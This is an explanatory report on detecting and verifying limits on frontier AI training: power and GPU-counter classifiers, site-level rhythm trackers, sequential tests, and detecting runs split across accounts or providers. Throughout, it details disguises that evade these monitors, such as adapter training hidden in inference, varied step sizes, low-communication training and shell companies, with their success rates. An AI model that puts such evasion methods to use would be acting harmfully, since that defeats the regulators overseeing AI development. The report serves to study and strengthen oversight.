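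Still, a strong base model doesn't necessarily require a run above the legal thresholds. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, backslashN points out that this figure includes RL and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26. Even so, most of the 2026 models took too few operations to reach the thresholds in California and New York.

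Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a "pre-screen" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. This seems right for a regulator who can then test the model, but an inspector with only coarse signals cannot do that. A developer can also start from a base model that it trained before the rule took effect or that someone else published.

### When a limit on one phase moves work to another

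Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One measure for these limits would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A lower value means better prediction.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but objects that this measure doesn't depend on RL at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss (another way to express perplexity) but score 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

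Kaplan also worries that a limit covering only pretraining would give companies a reason to put more effort into RL, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore leave progress at no less than about half its speed, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, or for companies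 that could improve only through RL and longer reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a perplexity limit because an incomplete rule can provide more time and companies could add other limits later.

The meters create the same incentive. A cap on traffic between pods affects pretraining most, and so does an alarm that looks for full gradients or a one-second rhythm in the power. Companies that wanted to avoid either would have a reason to shift work to RL, synthetic data and adapters, which are the hardest to identify from the coarse signals. A limit on all operations at a site doesn't create this incentive, but it also restricts serving customers, which most proposals want to permit.

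In the table, N refers to the model doing the work. Where no measurements exist, the entries follow from how each method works.

| Case | Operations per token | Traffic between groups of accelerators | Power | What the signals suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6N | Full gradients at every step | High, with regular dips | Training |
| Reinforcement learning | 2N to generate, 6N to train | Weights to the generating chips, text back | Steady on generating chips, low on training chips in Olmo 3 | Mostly inference |
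| Small adapters | About 4N | A small fraction of the full gradient | Like training, with shorter dips | Training, if the job is large enough to notice |
| Synthetic data | 2N | Text | Steady and high | Inference |
| Distillation | 2N for the teacher, 6N for the student | Text, or much more if the teacher sends probabilities | Mostly like inference | Inference, plus a small training run |
| Bulk evaluation | 2N | Text | Steady and high | Inference |
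| Deployed model that keeps learning | 2N to serve, plus 6N for tokens it trains on | Occasional updates to every copy | Follows demand, with some training | Inference with software updates |
| Long reasoning | 2N, over many more tokens | Very little for the work done | Like other inference | Inference |

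## How accurately workloads can be told apart

Totals and averages don't distinguish bulk evaluation from reinforcement learning, or a server processing long prompts from one training a model. Readings taken every second, or thousands of times a second, can distinguish these workloads better.

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a single fixed measure could identify training. They used the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, which is typically high in training. Of 286 setups that ran models on an H100 without training them, 101 (35 percent) had values within the range for training. Language models reading prompts could have almost exactly the same values as training. A detector has to use changes over time to tell such cases from training.

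*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early public test of this idea, meant to help data centers run more efficiently. It released records of 3,430 supercomputer jobs, each of which trained one of 26 kinds of neural network. The records covered one minute of seven sensor readings per GPU, including power, temperature and memory use, taken about nine times a second. The best program identified the right kind of network 93 percent of the time. It used only how much each reading varied and how the readings rose and fell together, which reduced 3,780 numbers per job to 28. The same program was right only 82 percent of the time when given the first minute of a job, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

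All of those jobs were training runs, and nobody tried to disguise them. Heim and colleagues also doubted that such results would apply to commercial data centers, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, using standard software and few kinds of hardware. Studies from 2026 compare training with inference and consider operators who try to evade detection.

### Nine counters, once a second

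Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads 1,404 times on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

The detector divides the nine readings from each chip into 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers for each window. Some are averages, and others describe how the readings change over time, such as how closely the power resembles its value a few seconds earlier or how quickly memory fills up. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers to reach a classification, and the most common result among the trees is used.

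The version meant for practical use first classifies work as AI or not, then classifies the AI work as training or not. The second step doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator can't disguise training just by running it at the power level of an inference server.

The detector classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of the windows of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. When trained on data from eight of the nine GPU models, it was more than 99 percent accurate on the remaining one. When trained on data from a single consumer GPU, its error rate on data center chips was often above 50 percent. A verifier therefore needs examples from a wide range of hardware, but not necessarily from every chip it will monitor.

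Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds designing ways to disguise training from their own detector and retraining the detector to catch them. A detector trained only on ordinary jobs caught between 6 and 96 percent of the first round's disguised training. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught all the training that used that disguise. A real evader would try something new, so the more important test leaves one type of disguise out of the detector's examples and measures how often the detector catches it. The detector caught 15 of the 20 types at least 90 percent of the time.

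The detector did best on training spread over several GPUs, where it caught at least 99.6 percent of runs even when the disguise was new to it. Such training produces traffic between chips, which an evader has to disguise on every chip. The detector did worst against disguises that Rahman and Tajdari designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked. When these disguises were new to it, it caught 87 percent of the runs that trained the whole model and 43 percent of the runs that trained a small adapter amid a lot of inference.

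The result for several GPUs matters most for frontier training, but the largest test used eight GPUs in one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because of its heavy communication. They had no recordings of a service that answers many users at once. Such services could be most of the permitted work at a site like the inspector's, so the false-alarm rate there could be quite different from 3.06 percent.

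A power meter at the wall socket can detect load that the GPU's own counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari used both to measure 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The computer drew 68 to 80 watts outside the GPU during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy.

### A probe on the power cable

An external sensor doesn't depend on counters that a dishonest operator might falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI.

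A two-step random forest classified these recordings as training, inference or other work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on AI models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, so a slower recorder would also work.

Training stood out mainly because the current dips briefly when the chip updates the weights, probably while it waits for data from memory. Inference has no such step. The probe detects changes in current but not its steady level, so it can help classify workloads but can't replace a meter that measures total energy.

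Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training in four kinds of disguise. On the four models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The detector caught at least 99 percent of three kinds even when it had no examples of them. It caught the fourth kind, adapter training mixed with a lot of inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. This kind resembles the disguise that was hardest to detect in Rahman and Tajdari's study.

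In that disguise, the change of weights took up only about 1 percent of the recording and hardly affected figures calculated over all five seconds. An extra rule that searched for the dip itself raised detection to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp chose its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had held back for testing.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200, with much less reassuring results. One detector, which had learned from disguised training, caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labeled every window of permitted prompt processing as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of the prompt processing but completely missed one of the three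 hidden runs. A verifier who knew only the 97 percent figure could not have predicted either failure. The two studies sampled the current at different rates and ran different models, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson also built a detector that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will run, the verifier records the current the chip draws while doing that work, and the detector later flags anything that looks different. To hide training, an operator then has to make it look like the declared job, which is harder than making it look like anything other than training.

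The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip running a small language model. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The detector caught them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

However, the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms during inference, but so short a test can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour. If the inspector put a probe on each of the 50,000 accelerators at a large site, even one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours would add up to about 5,700 an hour.

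An alarm from this detector means that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when running programs were unrelated to AI. The verifier must therefore record every kind of permitted work, preferably on several days. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all prompt processing. In a separate check, a detector with a few minutes of reference recordings from one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A service with many models and changing demand would need far more reference recordings, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works in that case.

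A verifier can learn from false alarms that the reference is incomplete. An operator who secretly trains during the reference recording can cause a worse problem, because the detector may then miss later training without raising any false alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends running known training from time to time to check that the detector still responds. This test has to closely resemble the hidden work, since a weakened detector may still recognize ordinary training.

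### The rhythm of a whole site

A single meter on the main power cable would be much easier to install than 50,000 probes. It can work because the accelerators in a large training run compute and pause together, so their power swings add up, while inference serves user requests that arrive at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which training's large, simultaneous peaks left only about 3 percent of the rated power unused, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

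*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson et al.) looks for a cycle of roughly one second, but the cycle's frequency can vary. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated GPU or a congested link can change the frequency for seconds to hours. In the paper's simulations, a conventional test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a steady average frequency. The test caught 59 percent when the frequency drifted by about 0.1 cycles per second, and 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4.

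They therefore use a tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. Divide the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Compare each frequency with the median for that frame, and take the logarithm of the ratio.
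4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score.

The score is

V = (1/36) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here k_j is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, numbered from lowest to highest, and L(k_j, j) is the logarithm from the third step. The second sum subtracts one point for every position the path moves between frames. A path that follows the strong, slowly changing rhythm of training loses few points. Inference also produces strong swings, but at scattered frequencies, so a path that jumps between them loses more points than it gains.

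The researchers set the alarm level so that 1 percent of simulated sites without a large training run would exceed it. The tracker then caught at least 96 percent of the training runs, even with the strongest drift they tried. The large run accounted for 90 percent of the AI load in these tests.

The half-second limit on averaging matters because a one-second average combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle into an almost constant figure. In the simulations, averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32 percent, and taking one reading a second instead of two reduced it to 33 percent.

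Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of changing the training schedule to hide the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. The tracker caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. The main exception was varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree, which hid up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. With this method, the chips run at full speed, but the model learns less from the same amount of data. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the most effective version needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If that also held for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, training at the inspector's site would take about six weeks instead of 22 days.

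### How far to trust the simulated traces

All these results for whole sites come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu based it on published research and public power records from supercomputers, because measurements from the newest AI data centers were not public. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of such simulations, notes that nobody can confirm the patterns of real facilities without their owners' data. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference part, so that rate is the less certain of the two main results.

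The regular swings in power may be larger in real training than in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that power drops by about 30 percent while the accelerators synchronize, whereas *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at 80 percent for an H100. But these swings can destabilize the power grid, so data center companies have good reason to remove them. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that turns sudden drops into gradual changes over tens of seconds. If a site installed it, the verifier would have to put the meter between this supply and the chips.

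Moving the meter would not help if the chips themselves smoothed the load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs dummy calculations on the accelerators to keep their power steady. On a large training cluster, it removed the visible pulses and slowed training by less than 3 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, filling the pauses in a similar way did not hide any runs from the tracker. They haven't tested the tracker on readings from a real cluster running this software, so a steady load is weak evidence that a site isn't training.

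The opposite mistake is also possible, because other loads can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five that train no model:

- training steps whose results the operator discards;
- the calculation of gradients without any change to the weights;
- a repetitive program unrelated to AI;
- a power controller that switches up and down;
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts.

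Three methods of separating training from inference, all of which had worked perfectly on the simulated traces, labeled each of the five loads as training at least 97 percent of the time. A better detector could not fix the error on the first load, because the chips do the same work whether or not anyone keeps the results. The other loads are more likely to occur innocently. On a real A100, for example, the chip's power control produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, which overlaps the tracker's range.

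Even a much faster oscillation could cause a false alarm if the verifier used a cheap meter. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second that lasted two hours near a group of data centers in the service area of the utility Dominion. A meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would record it as 0.7 cycles per second, as a fast wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 96 percent of the false signal.

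### When most jobs are permitted

Suppose a cloud company monitors 10,000 jobs, of which 1 percent are training and the rest are not. It classifies one 30-second window from each with Rahman and Tajdari's detector. The expected numbers of alarms are

true alarms: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

Three out of four alarms are therefore false, although the detector is about 97 percent accurate on these jobs. In the original study, 97.4 percent of flagged windows really were training, but more than half of the runs in that study were training runs. The same detector gives very different results when training is more or less common:

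| Share of jobs that are training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

If 1 percent of jobs were training and the company wanted nine out of ten alarms to be correct, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.11 percent. The measured rate is 28 times higher. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more training. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report every flagged customer to a regulator.

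Heim and colleagues suggest leaving out all jobs too small to matter before classifying the rest. If only 400 of the 10,000 jobs were large enough, and these included all 100 training jobs, there would be 9 false alarms instead of 303, and 92 percent of alarms would be correct. Cluster size alone is weak evidence of training, but it makes the other evidence much more useful. They also recommend asking customers to declare what they intend to run, and investigating further when the detector is uncertain.

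Even a correct alarm may come from a small experiment, so the share of alarms caused by prohibited runs could be far lower than the table suggests.

### Watching for longer

A large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can collect thousands of windows before deciding. If it raised an alarm for every flagged window, a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent per 30-second window would produce 88 false alarms a day for a permitted job. The facility tracker's false-positive rate is only 1 percent per five-minute window, but if its errors were independent, a site with no large training run would still have a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm a day.

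The cloud company can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged windows before it investigates a job. Suppose it checks three windows per job and investigates only jobs flagged in all three, and that errors in different windows are independent. The chance of a false alarm for a permitted job is then 0.0306³, or about 0.003 percent. The expected number of false alarms falls from 303 to 0.3, and the company still finds 97 of the 100 training jobs.

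Sequential tests extend this idea by adding up evidence until there is enough for a decision. Kimpson and colleagues use one for the facility tracker. They compare each window's score with 5,000 scores from simulated sites without a large training run and calculate

p = (1 + number of those scores at least as high) / 5,001

e = 1 / (2√p)

A typical window without training has p near 0.5 and e near 0.7. A window that scores higher than 99 percent of simulated windows has an e of about 5, and the highest possible e is about 35. The verifier multiplies the e values from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

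The limit works like a series of fair bets. The average value of e is at most 1 when there is no training, so a gambler who started with one dollar and staked everything on each window could not expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the game lasts. The verifier can therefore check the result after every window and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1 percent. If the verifier knows exactly how likely each reading is with and without training, the method can take the form of a much older test by Abraham Wald, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains. Unlike Wald's test, it never ends with a finding that there was no training.

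In the simulations, the test raised false alarms on 3 of 2,000 days without a large training run, close to the intended rate. When runs used the disguise that hid 73 percent of five-minute windows, the test detected 44 percent of the runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day.

Most of the remaining 13 percent would also go undetected over a longer observation period, because a run keeps roughly the same rhythm from one window to the next, and at some rhythms the disguise works almost every time. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would probably never catch them. An operator who knew which rhythms evade the test could choose one.

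The test also takes longer to detect training if the verifier starts it long before the training begins. During honest work, the product shrinks by about 18 percent per window on a typical day. After a month, a new training run would need about 39 hours of the highest possible scores to trigger an alarm. Restarting the test every day avoids this, but the 0.1 percent risk of a false alarm then applies each day, so a verifier with 1,000 sites should expect about one a day.

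*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative-sum test, which handles late starts differently. The test is meant to warn grid operators when data centers at several substations change their power together. It adds up how far a measure of this common movement is above normal, and resets to zero whenever the sum would become negative. Honest periods therefore don't delay a later alarm, but a test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false one. So far, the researchers have tried it only on a simulated power grid.

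### Errors that repeat

Repeated observation helps mostly when errors are independent. A detector that misclassifies a permitted job because of random noise will probably classify it correctly in the next window, but one that misclassifies it because prompt processing looks like training will repeat the error in later windows.

Suppose that 30 of the cloud company's 303 false alarms come from jobs that the detector misclassifies every time. Requiring three flagged windows would remove almost all of the other 273, but the 30 would remain however many windows were required. With three windows, about a quarter of the alarms would be false, compared with fewer than one in 300 if all the errors were independent.

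Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many errors repeat. Their detector's accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from random noise, longer windows should have removed more of them. The published detector that labeled all of Kimpson's prompt processing as training is an extreme case, because watching for longer would not have corrected it.

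Multiplying the e values from successive windows makes such errors worse. A permitted load with a steady one-second rhythm could produce an e of 5 in every window and reach the limit of 1,000 after five windows, or 25 minutes. According to *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), two values can be multiplied if the second still averages at most 1 when there is nothing to find, whatever the first one was. A site with an unusual but permitted load breaks this condition. Averaging the values is always valid, but the average in this example would stay at 5 and never trigger an alarm, even if the load was training.

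Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from readings taken at the site when it is known not to be training, and keeping a list of the site's harmless rhythms. This should prevent many repeated false alarms. But someone has to verify that the operator isn't training during those readings, and an operator who knows the list can give a training run one of the listed rhythms.

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. If 1,000 accelerators run the same unusual job, their 1,000 alarms are closer to one piece of evidence than to 1,000. Adding a sensor that makes different mistakes is more useful. For example, a power controller can imitate the rhythm of training but sends no gradients between servers, so a traffic meter could show that it isn't training. Mass prompt processing may look like training on both the power meter and the traffic meter if it moves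 large caches between servers. The verifier would then need the operator's records or an inspection to tell the two apart.

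## Splitting a run across accounts, providers and time

Even a perfect classifier assesses one job at a time, but the legal thresholds apply to all the compute that goes into a model. A developer may therefore try to divide a run so that no single job looks large. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or disguising a training run to avoid regulation. They compare it to structuring in banking, where some customers make several smaller cash deposits because American banks must report those above $10,000. They distinguish three forms of compute structuring.

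- **Sequential parts:** the developer trains under one account, saves the partly trained weights and continues from them under another account or with another provider.
- **Parallel parts:** several accounts each train a copy of the model at the same time and exchange updates.
- **Disguise:** the developer makes training look like other work, such as inference or a weather simulation.

Sequential splitting is the easiest because the training hardly changes. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need four parts to keep each below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The weights, about 810 GB, would move only three times, so measuring network traffic would reveal little. Parts trained in parallel have to exchange data throughout the run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) consider parallel splitting much more feasible than it used to be, because newer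 methods can synchronize up to 500 times less. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

The parts of a split training run have to exchange weights or updates, so in principle they leave more evidence than split bank deposits, which need no connection with one another. But to detect the exchange, someone has to be able to see both ends of the transfer.

### Sorting jobs and adding them up

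Seferis and Fist have cloud customers in mind, not operators who own their hardware. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and similar data without seeing its content.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
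5. Developers want to finish a run within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist consider a method "effectively safe" if it forces a hidden run to last three years or more, because other developers will have overtaken the model by then. The method doesn't have to make the run impossible.

Their first algorithm classifies individual jobs. The provider calculates how many operations the rented chips could in theory have performed, divides this by the job's duration to get a rate, and looks up the bandwidth between servers. It then compares each figure with a threshold. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training".

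The operations threshold for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, or the parts of a divided run would go undetected. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a single-job threshold of 10^24, so a developer would have to split a run of 10^26 operations into more than 100 parts to keep each below it.

The second algorithm adds up the compute of all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It combines jobs that ran one after another, even if they are unrelated, but combines simultaneous jobs only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the sum reaches the legal threshold, or the combined rate reaches the rate threshold, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

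The data limit for simultaneous jobs is the size of a frontier model times the number of updates, lowered by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For Llama, 810 GB times roughly a million training steps is 810,000 TB, and a thousandth of that gives a limit of 810 TB. A training method that synchronized 500 times less often would still move about 1,600 TB per copy. The algorithm would link the jobs, but their traffic would exceed the limit by only a factor of two.

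Seferis and Fist propose algorithms and explain why they should work, but they report no field trial, no test on recorded jobs and no estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### What the rate threshold amounts to

The rate test is the strongest part of the design against sequential splitting. A customer who keeps the same chips busy has the same rate whether the work is one job or fifty. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold so low that a frontier run below it takes three to four years. With 10^26 operations and three years, it is

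10^26 / (3 × 3.16 × 10^7 s) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second,

which is the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. Since the algorithm uses the theoretical speed of the chips, any customer who rents that many is over the threshold, whatever the chips are doing. The rate test is therefore really a cluster-size threshold, applied to customers instead of sites and nearly a hundred times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. It is also stricter than intended. At 40 percent utilization, 1,070 H100s would need seven and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. A provider that measured actual operations could set the limit at about 2,700 chips.

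The table applies the same calculation to lower legal thresholds, with rents based on Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

| Legal threshold | Rate that reaches it in three years | H100s at peak speed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California, New York) | 1.1 × 10^18 per second | 1,070 | $14–28 million |
| 10^25 (EU) | 1.1 × 10^17 per second | 107 | $1.4–2.8 million |
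| 10^24 (treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 1.1 × 10^16 per second | 11 | $140,000–290,000 |

Many ordinary customers would exceed even the highest of these. MiniMax, a mid-sized Chinese developer, spent five to ten times $14–28 million a year on research computing alone. The earlier example of a Llama-sized chatbot with 100 million users averages 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second without training anything. The 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 could supply about 1,900 customers at the threshold. A few large buyers take many of those chips, so the real number is lower, but could easily be in the hundreds. Under the EU's threshold, the test would flag almost any company or university group with 14 good servers.

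Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run. They expect few false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. Heim and Egan do estimate that fewer than a dozen actors train at the scale of 10^26 operations. But training at that scale means renting some 48,000 H100s for two months, and the rate test flags customers with a forty-fifth as many. If it flagged 500 customers and a dozen of them were training frontier models, inspectors would have to clear the other 488 in some other way.

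Classifier accuracy matters here. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole defense fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool their provider. Seferis and Fist think precise classification is unnecessary, since the thresholds flag a large job whatever it looks like. Both can be right, because a disguised run would still be on the list of flagged customers, but without a good classifier that list would be too long to be of much use. The hardest disguises fooled Rahman and Tajdari's detector more than half the time.

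The three-year target also depends on other developers continuing to make progress. Rahman similarly assumes that a developer has at most two years, which would raise the rate threshold to about 1,600 H100s. But if a treaty halted frontier training everywhere, nobody would overtake a slow run, and a government might be willing to wait five years for a model that no rival was allowed to build.

Better algorithms also shift the threshold. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and the corresponding computing rate would be that of 40 H100s. They recommend revising the thresholds regularly, but these revisions would cover more and more ordinary customers unless typical clusters also shrank.

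### Whether a disguise can only add

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training run only by adding fake activity to it. The operations, rate and bandwidth that the training needs "can never decrease by masking", so a job that exceeds the thresholds without a disguise will also exceed them with one.

The claim holds up well for operations. In small-scale training, the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' power meter raised the computation needed by 93 to 267 percent. The same increase would bring a run of Llama's size to between 7.3 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations, possibly past the thresholds in California and New York. Better algorithms can reduce the operations a model needs, but a developer can't produce them on demand before an inspection.

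The rate can fall, because a developer can rent fewer chips for longer. The limit on time is supposed to deal with that.

Bandwidth is different, because the amount of data that copies of a model exchange depends on the training method. A developer can eliminate most of this traffic by switching to a low-communication method. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test on four A100s, traffic fell by a factor of about 100. Below some minimum, the copies presumably no longer form one good model, but nobody knows what that minimum is for a frontier model.

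The first algorithm still labels a big job "potentially training" when its bandwidth is low, since a high rate or a large number of operations is enough. Low bandwidth is a problem for the second algorithm, which counts parallel jobs together only if they exchange enough data. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts can train almost independently. They doubt that this is a problem yet, for three reasons: a thousandfold reduction still leaves a lot of data to exchange for a frontier model, the exchanges would come at regular intervals, and experiments had used only about 32 accelerators.

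The point about regular intervals is the weakest. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that volunteers and companies trained over the internet, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and they expect developers could blur the pattern further. Seferis and Fist also suggest that a training job that exchanges data with the outside is suspicious in itself. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers, which already made that suggestion doubtful. Applying it now would implicate many lawful runs.

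A provider could drop the data condition and add up the compute for everything a customer runs at the same time. A customer could then no longer avoid detection within one account by using low-communication training, but the provider would also flag more customers who run a lot of unrelated work. The test would depend entirely on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer.

### Who the customers are, and who can add them up

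Seferis and Fist say that providers already record names, billing addresses, payment cards, internet addresses and devices. These identify the account holder, but not necessarily who controls the account. A developer could rent through shell companies, each with its own name and card. Heim and Egan therefore recommend that providers also ask for a customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) and key personnel, as banks do. Financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on such compliance in 2022, yet people still split transactions to stay below reporting thresholds. Cloud companies would have far fewer customers to check, at least if the checks began near 10^26 operations.

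If a developer splits a run at the threshold evenly among ten providers, each one sees only a tenth of it, so the warnings Heim and Egan propose at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would never go off. To catch a run split among k providers, a system must compare all customers who use at least 1/k of the threshold. For a ten-way split of 10^26 operations, that requires records of every customer who uses at least 10^25.

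The assumption of fewer than ten providers also looks doubtful. Heim and colleagues listed nine leading ones in 2024, including Apple and Meta, which mostly supply themselves. That list left out CoreWeave, and SpaceX has since begun renting out capacity. Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter, which is probably true for an undivided run. But a split run can also use providers too small to host all of it. Each tenth of the 60-day run would need 4,800 H100s, which draw about five megawatts. Heim and Egan cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above ten megawatts worldwide. Only a minority of those held AI chips then, but part of a run could go uncounted at any provider left out of the exchange. The same applies to data centers that AI companies own, which is why Heim and colleagues want internal use to count as if it were a customer's.

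Providers that compete for customers are reluctant to share their customer lists, and antitrust law may forbid it. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere. Providers could also limit the antitrust problem by reporting only to the government. Identifying customers is harder than the cryptography, which can only match names that are the same on both lists and would miss a customer that used a different shell company with each provider.

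Runs split across borders are even harder to detect. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is that the United States, the EU and China would need to agree on a common body, and suggest that providers might share information voluntarily in the meantime. Heim and Egan warn that if the United States acted alone, customers might switch to providers in countries with fewer rules, and American providers might transfer ownership of their overseas data centers to foreign companies that the rules don't cover. Kryś and colleagues judged in July 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was advancing too slowly to keep up with the new training methods.

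Random inspection of chips avoids some of these problems because it has no threshold to stay under. Shavit proved that, under his scheme of stored weight snapshots, spreading a run over more chips for less time each can't lower the chance of detection. Suppose a run leaves 10,000 snapshots at a site with 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 100 chips at random. They miss every snapshot 37 percent of the time if the snapshots are on 1,000 chips, but only about three times in 100,000 if they are on 10,000 chips. The proof covers only chips in the pool that inspectors sample, so someone still has to register every provider's chips.

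*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that searching one site could reveal its links to the rest of the network, but that an evader can make those links hard to trace.

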